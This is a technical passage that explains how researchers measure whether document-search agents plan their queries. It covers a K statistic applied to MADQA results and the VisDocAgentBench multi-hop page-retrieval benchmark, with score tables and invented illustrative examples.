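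Suppose an agent answers five questions and gets three right, so *ȳ* is 0.6. A correct answer adds 0.4 to the total and a wrong one subtracts 0.6:

| Searches | Answer | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | Correct | +0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | Correct | +0.4 | 1.2 |
| 6 | Wrong | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 9 | Wrong | −0.6 | 0.0 |

The highest total is 1.2 and the lowest is 0, so *K* is 1.2. If the correct answers had come after one, three and nine searches, the totals would be 0.4, −0.2, 0.2, −0.4 and 0, and *K* would be 0.8. A lower *K* means accuracy depends less on the number of searches.

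A high *K* doesn't always mean wasted effort. If an agent got the first two questions wrong and the last three right, *K* would again be 1.2, even though its long searches succeeded. In MADQA, however, every system did better on questions that it answered after a single query.

With *N* questions and an accuracy of *p*, the highest possible *K* is *Np*(1 − *p*), so scores are easier to compare as a share of this maximum. The last column is calculated from the published results for the 500 test questions:

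| System | Correct answers (%) | *K* | Share of maximum *K* |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82.2 | 14.6 | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, agent | 82.2 | 25.8 | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, agent | 80.6 | 35.1 | 45% |
| GPT-5, agent | 77.7 | 52.6 | 61% |
| GPT-5 Mini, agent | 66.9 | 73.2 | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, recursive | 73.8 | 22.9 | 24% |

If effort and accuracy were unrelated, a system that got 82.2% right would still have a *K* of about 11 on average because of chance variation. The people's *K* is not far above that, so the number of searches they made barely predicted whether they would be right.

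Snowflake goes further and says that people spend their effort only on problems they are likely to solve. A low *K* can't show this, because a system that searched for a random length of time would also get a low *K*. People also did worse on questions that took them longer, with 86% right when they answered in under a minute and 68% when they took more than ten.

The last row of the table shows another limit of the measure. A recursive language model writes code to divide up the whole collection and sends the pieces to further model calls. With Gemini 3 Pro, this method had the lowest *K* of any automated system but was 8 points less accurate than the ordinary agent. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it cost about $850 for the test set and scored 70.5%, while the search agent cost $45 and scored 80.6%.

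### Does persistent search show a lack of planning?

Hard questions tend to take more searches and get more wrong answers, so a high *K* can reflect the difficulty of the questions even if every extra search was sensible. To show that the searches were wasted, researchers would have to stop the agent earlier and find that it did just as well.

Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from about 12% after one query to 82.2% by the end, which suggests that later queries helped it on average. When the first query missed the gold document, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found it later in more than 90% of cases, while GPT-4.1 Nano did so in only 12%.

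Persistence can thus make up for a poor first query, but a persistent agent hasn't necessarily planned. In a chain, planning means using what is on one page to decide what to look for next. An agent working on the invented annual report might search for "northern region sales", find a table of unexplained codes, and then search for a map or a list of regions. Another agent might try synonyms for "sales" until the map happened to appear. Both could need four searches and give the same answer.

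The researchers also measured how much each query differed from the one before. On a scale where 0 means no change in meaning, Claude Sonnet 4.5's queries changed by 0.38 on average and GPT-4.1 Nano's by 0.10. Systems that changed their queries more were generally more accurate. But GPT-4.1 Nano is a weaker model in many other ways, and a random new query would also score high on this measure. A more informative test would be whether a new query contains something the agent had just read, such as a name or a code.

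*CMASS* (2026), a later set of text-only search tests with GPT-6.1 Sol among the models tested, measures effort by counting searches and page reads, and progress by the share of a question's hops for which the agent retrieved a supporting document. Together, these measures can distinguish an agent that is collecting the evidence slowly from one that is making no progress. The paper cautions that its comparisons don't isolate the search policy from reasoning ability or prior knowledge.

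### VisDocAgentBench: finding a page through other pages

*VisDocAgentBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) tests more directly whether an agent can use one page to find another. It has 120 queries about 100 scientific papers, which total 2,375 pages. Each query describes one target page, and the system returns a ranked list of ten pages without having to answer a question.

There are 40 queries of each of three types. These invented examples show how they differ:

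- **Direct.** Find the page with a bar chart about kitchen recordings. The target page mentions both.
- **One bridge.** Find the bar chart of results on the benchmark made from kitchen recordings. One page gives the benchmark's name, StoveSet, and the chart on the target page uses only that name.
- **Two bridges.** Find the diagram of the model that did best on the benchmark made from kitchen recordings. The agent needs the name StoveSet, then the name of the winning model from a results table, and then the model's diagram.

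The names that connect the pages never appear in the query, so a retriever that matches the query to each page separately has little information for finding the target. The table gives the percentage of queries for which each system ranked the target first. The one-bridge scores for the retriever and Claude Opus 5 are calculated from the other scores.

| System | Direct | One bridge | Two bridges | All |
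|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron ColEmbed, one search | 97.5 | 20.0 | 2.5 | 40.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, agent | 85.0 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 5, agent | 92.5 | 62.5 | 47.5 | 67.5 |

The retriever was almost perfect on direct queries but found only one of the 40 two-bridge targets. The agents did much better on these with a weaker search tool, which on its own ranked the target first for only 20.8% of all queries. But results varied widely among agents with the same tool, and one version of Qwen3.5 did slightly worse than the tool alone.

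To test whether the agents did better only because they looked at more pages, Hu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-sol the 30 pages that the tool ranked highest for the original query and did not let it search again. It scored 53.3%, down from 61.7% for the full agent, which had looked at about 25 pages per query. So the choice of pages mattered as well as the number.

This is better evidence of planning than MADQA's step counts, but it isn't conclusive, because several different queries might find more useful pages than one, even if the agent wrote them all in advance. As a further control, researchers could make the agent write every query before it sees any results. If it still did as well, it would not need to use what it read to choose its queries.

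Finding the connecting pages was only part of the difficulty. Another test supplied those pages at the start, but the agent still had to find the target. On two-bridge queries, this raised the rate at which GPT-5.6-sol placed the target in its top ten from 52.5% to 75.0%. The rate at which it ranked the target first rose only from 40.0% to 45.0%, a difference of two queries.

According to the search records, GPT-5.6-sol's searches returned the target page 100 times across all 120 queries, but it opened only 85 of those pages. It rarely left out a target that it had opened. More searching would not fix the 15 cases in which it didn't open a target page that its searches had returned.

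VisDocAgentBench is small, and only six of its queries connect different documents. It also scores only the target page, so an agent could get credit for recognising the described chart without following the connections. The retriever's poor results suggest that this is hard to do in one search, but an agent can take up to 12 steps.

Hu and colleagues compare two of GPT-5.6-sol's attempts at two-bridge queries. In the successful one, the agent opened a connecting page and used it to write a better query, which found the target. In the other, it kept searching around the paper that contained the first clue and didn't follow the connection to a second paper. The target appeared only in the results of its last search, and the agent never opened the target.
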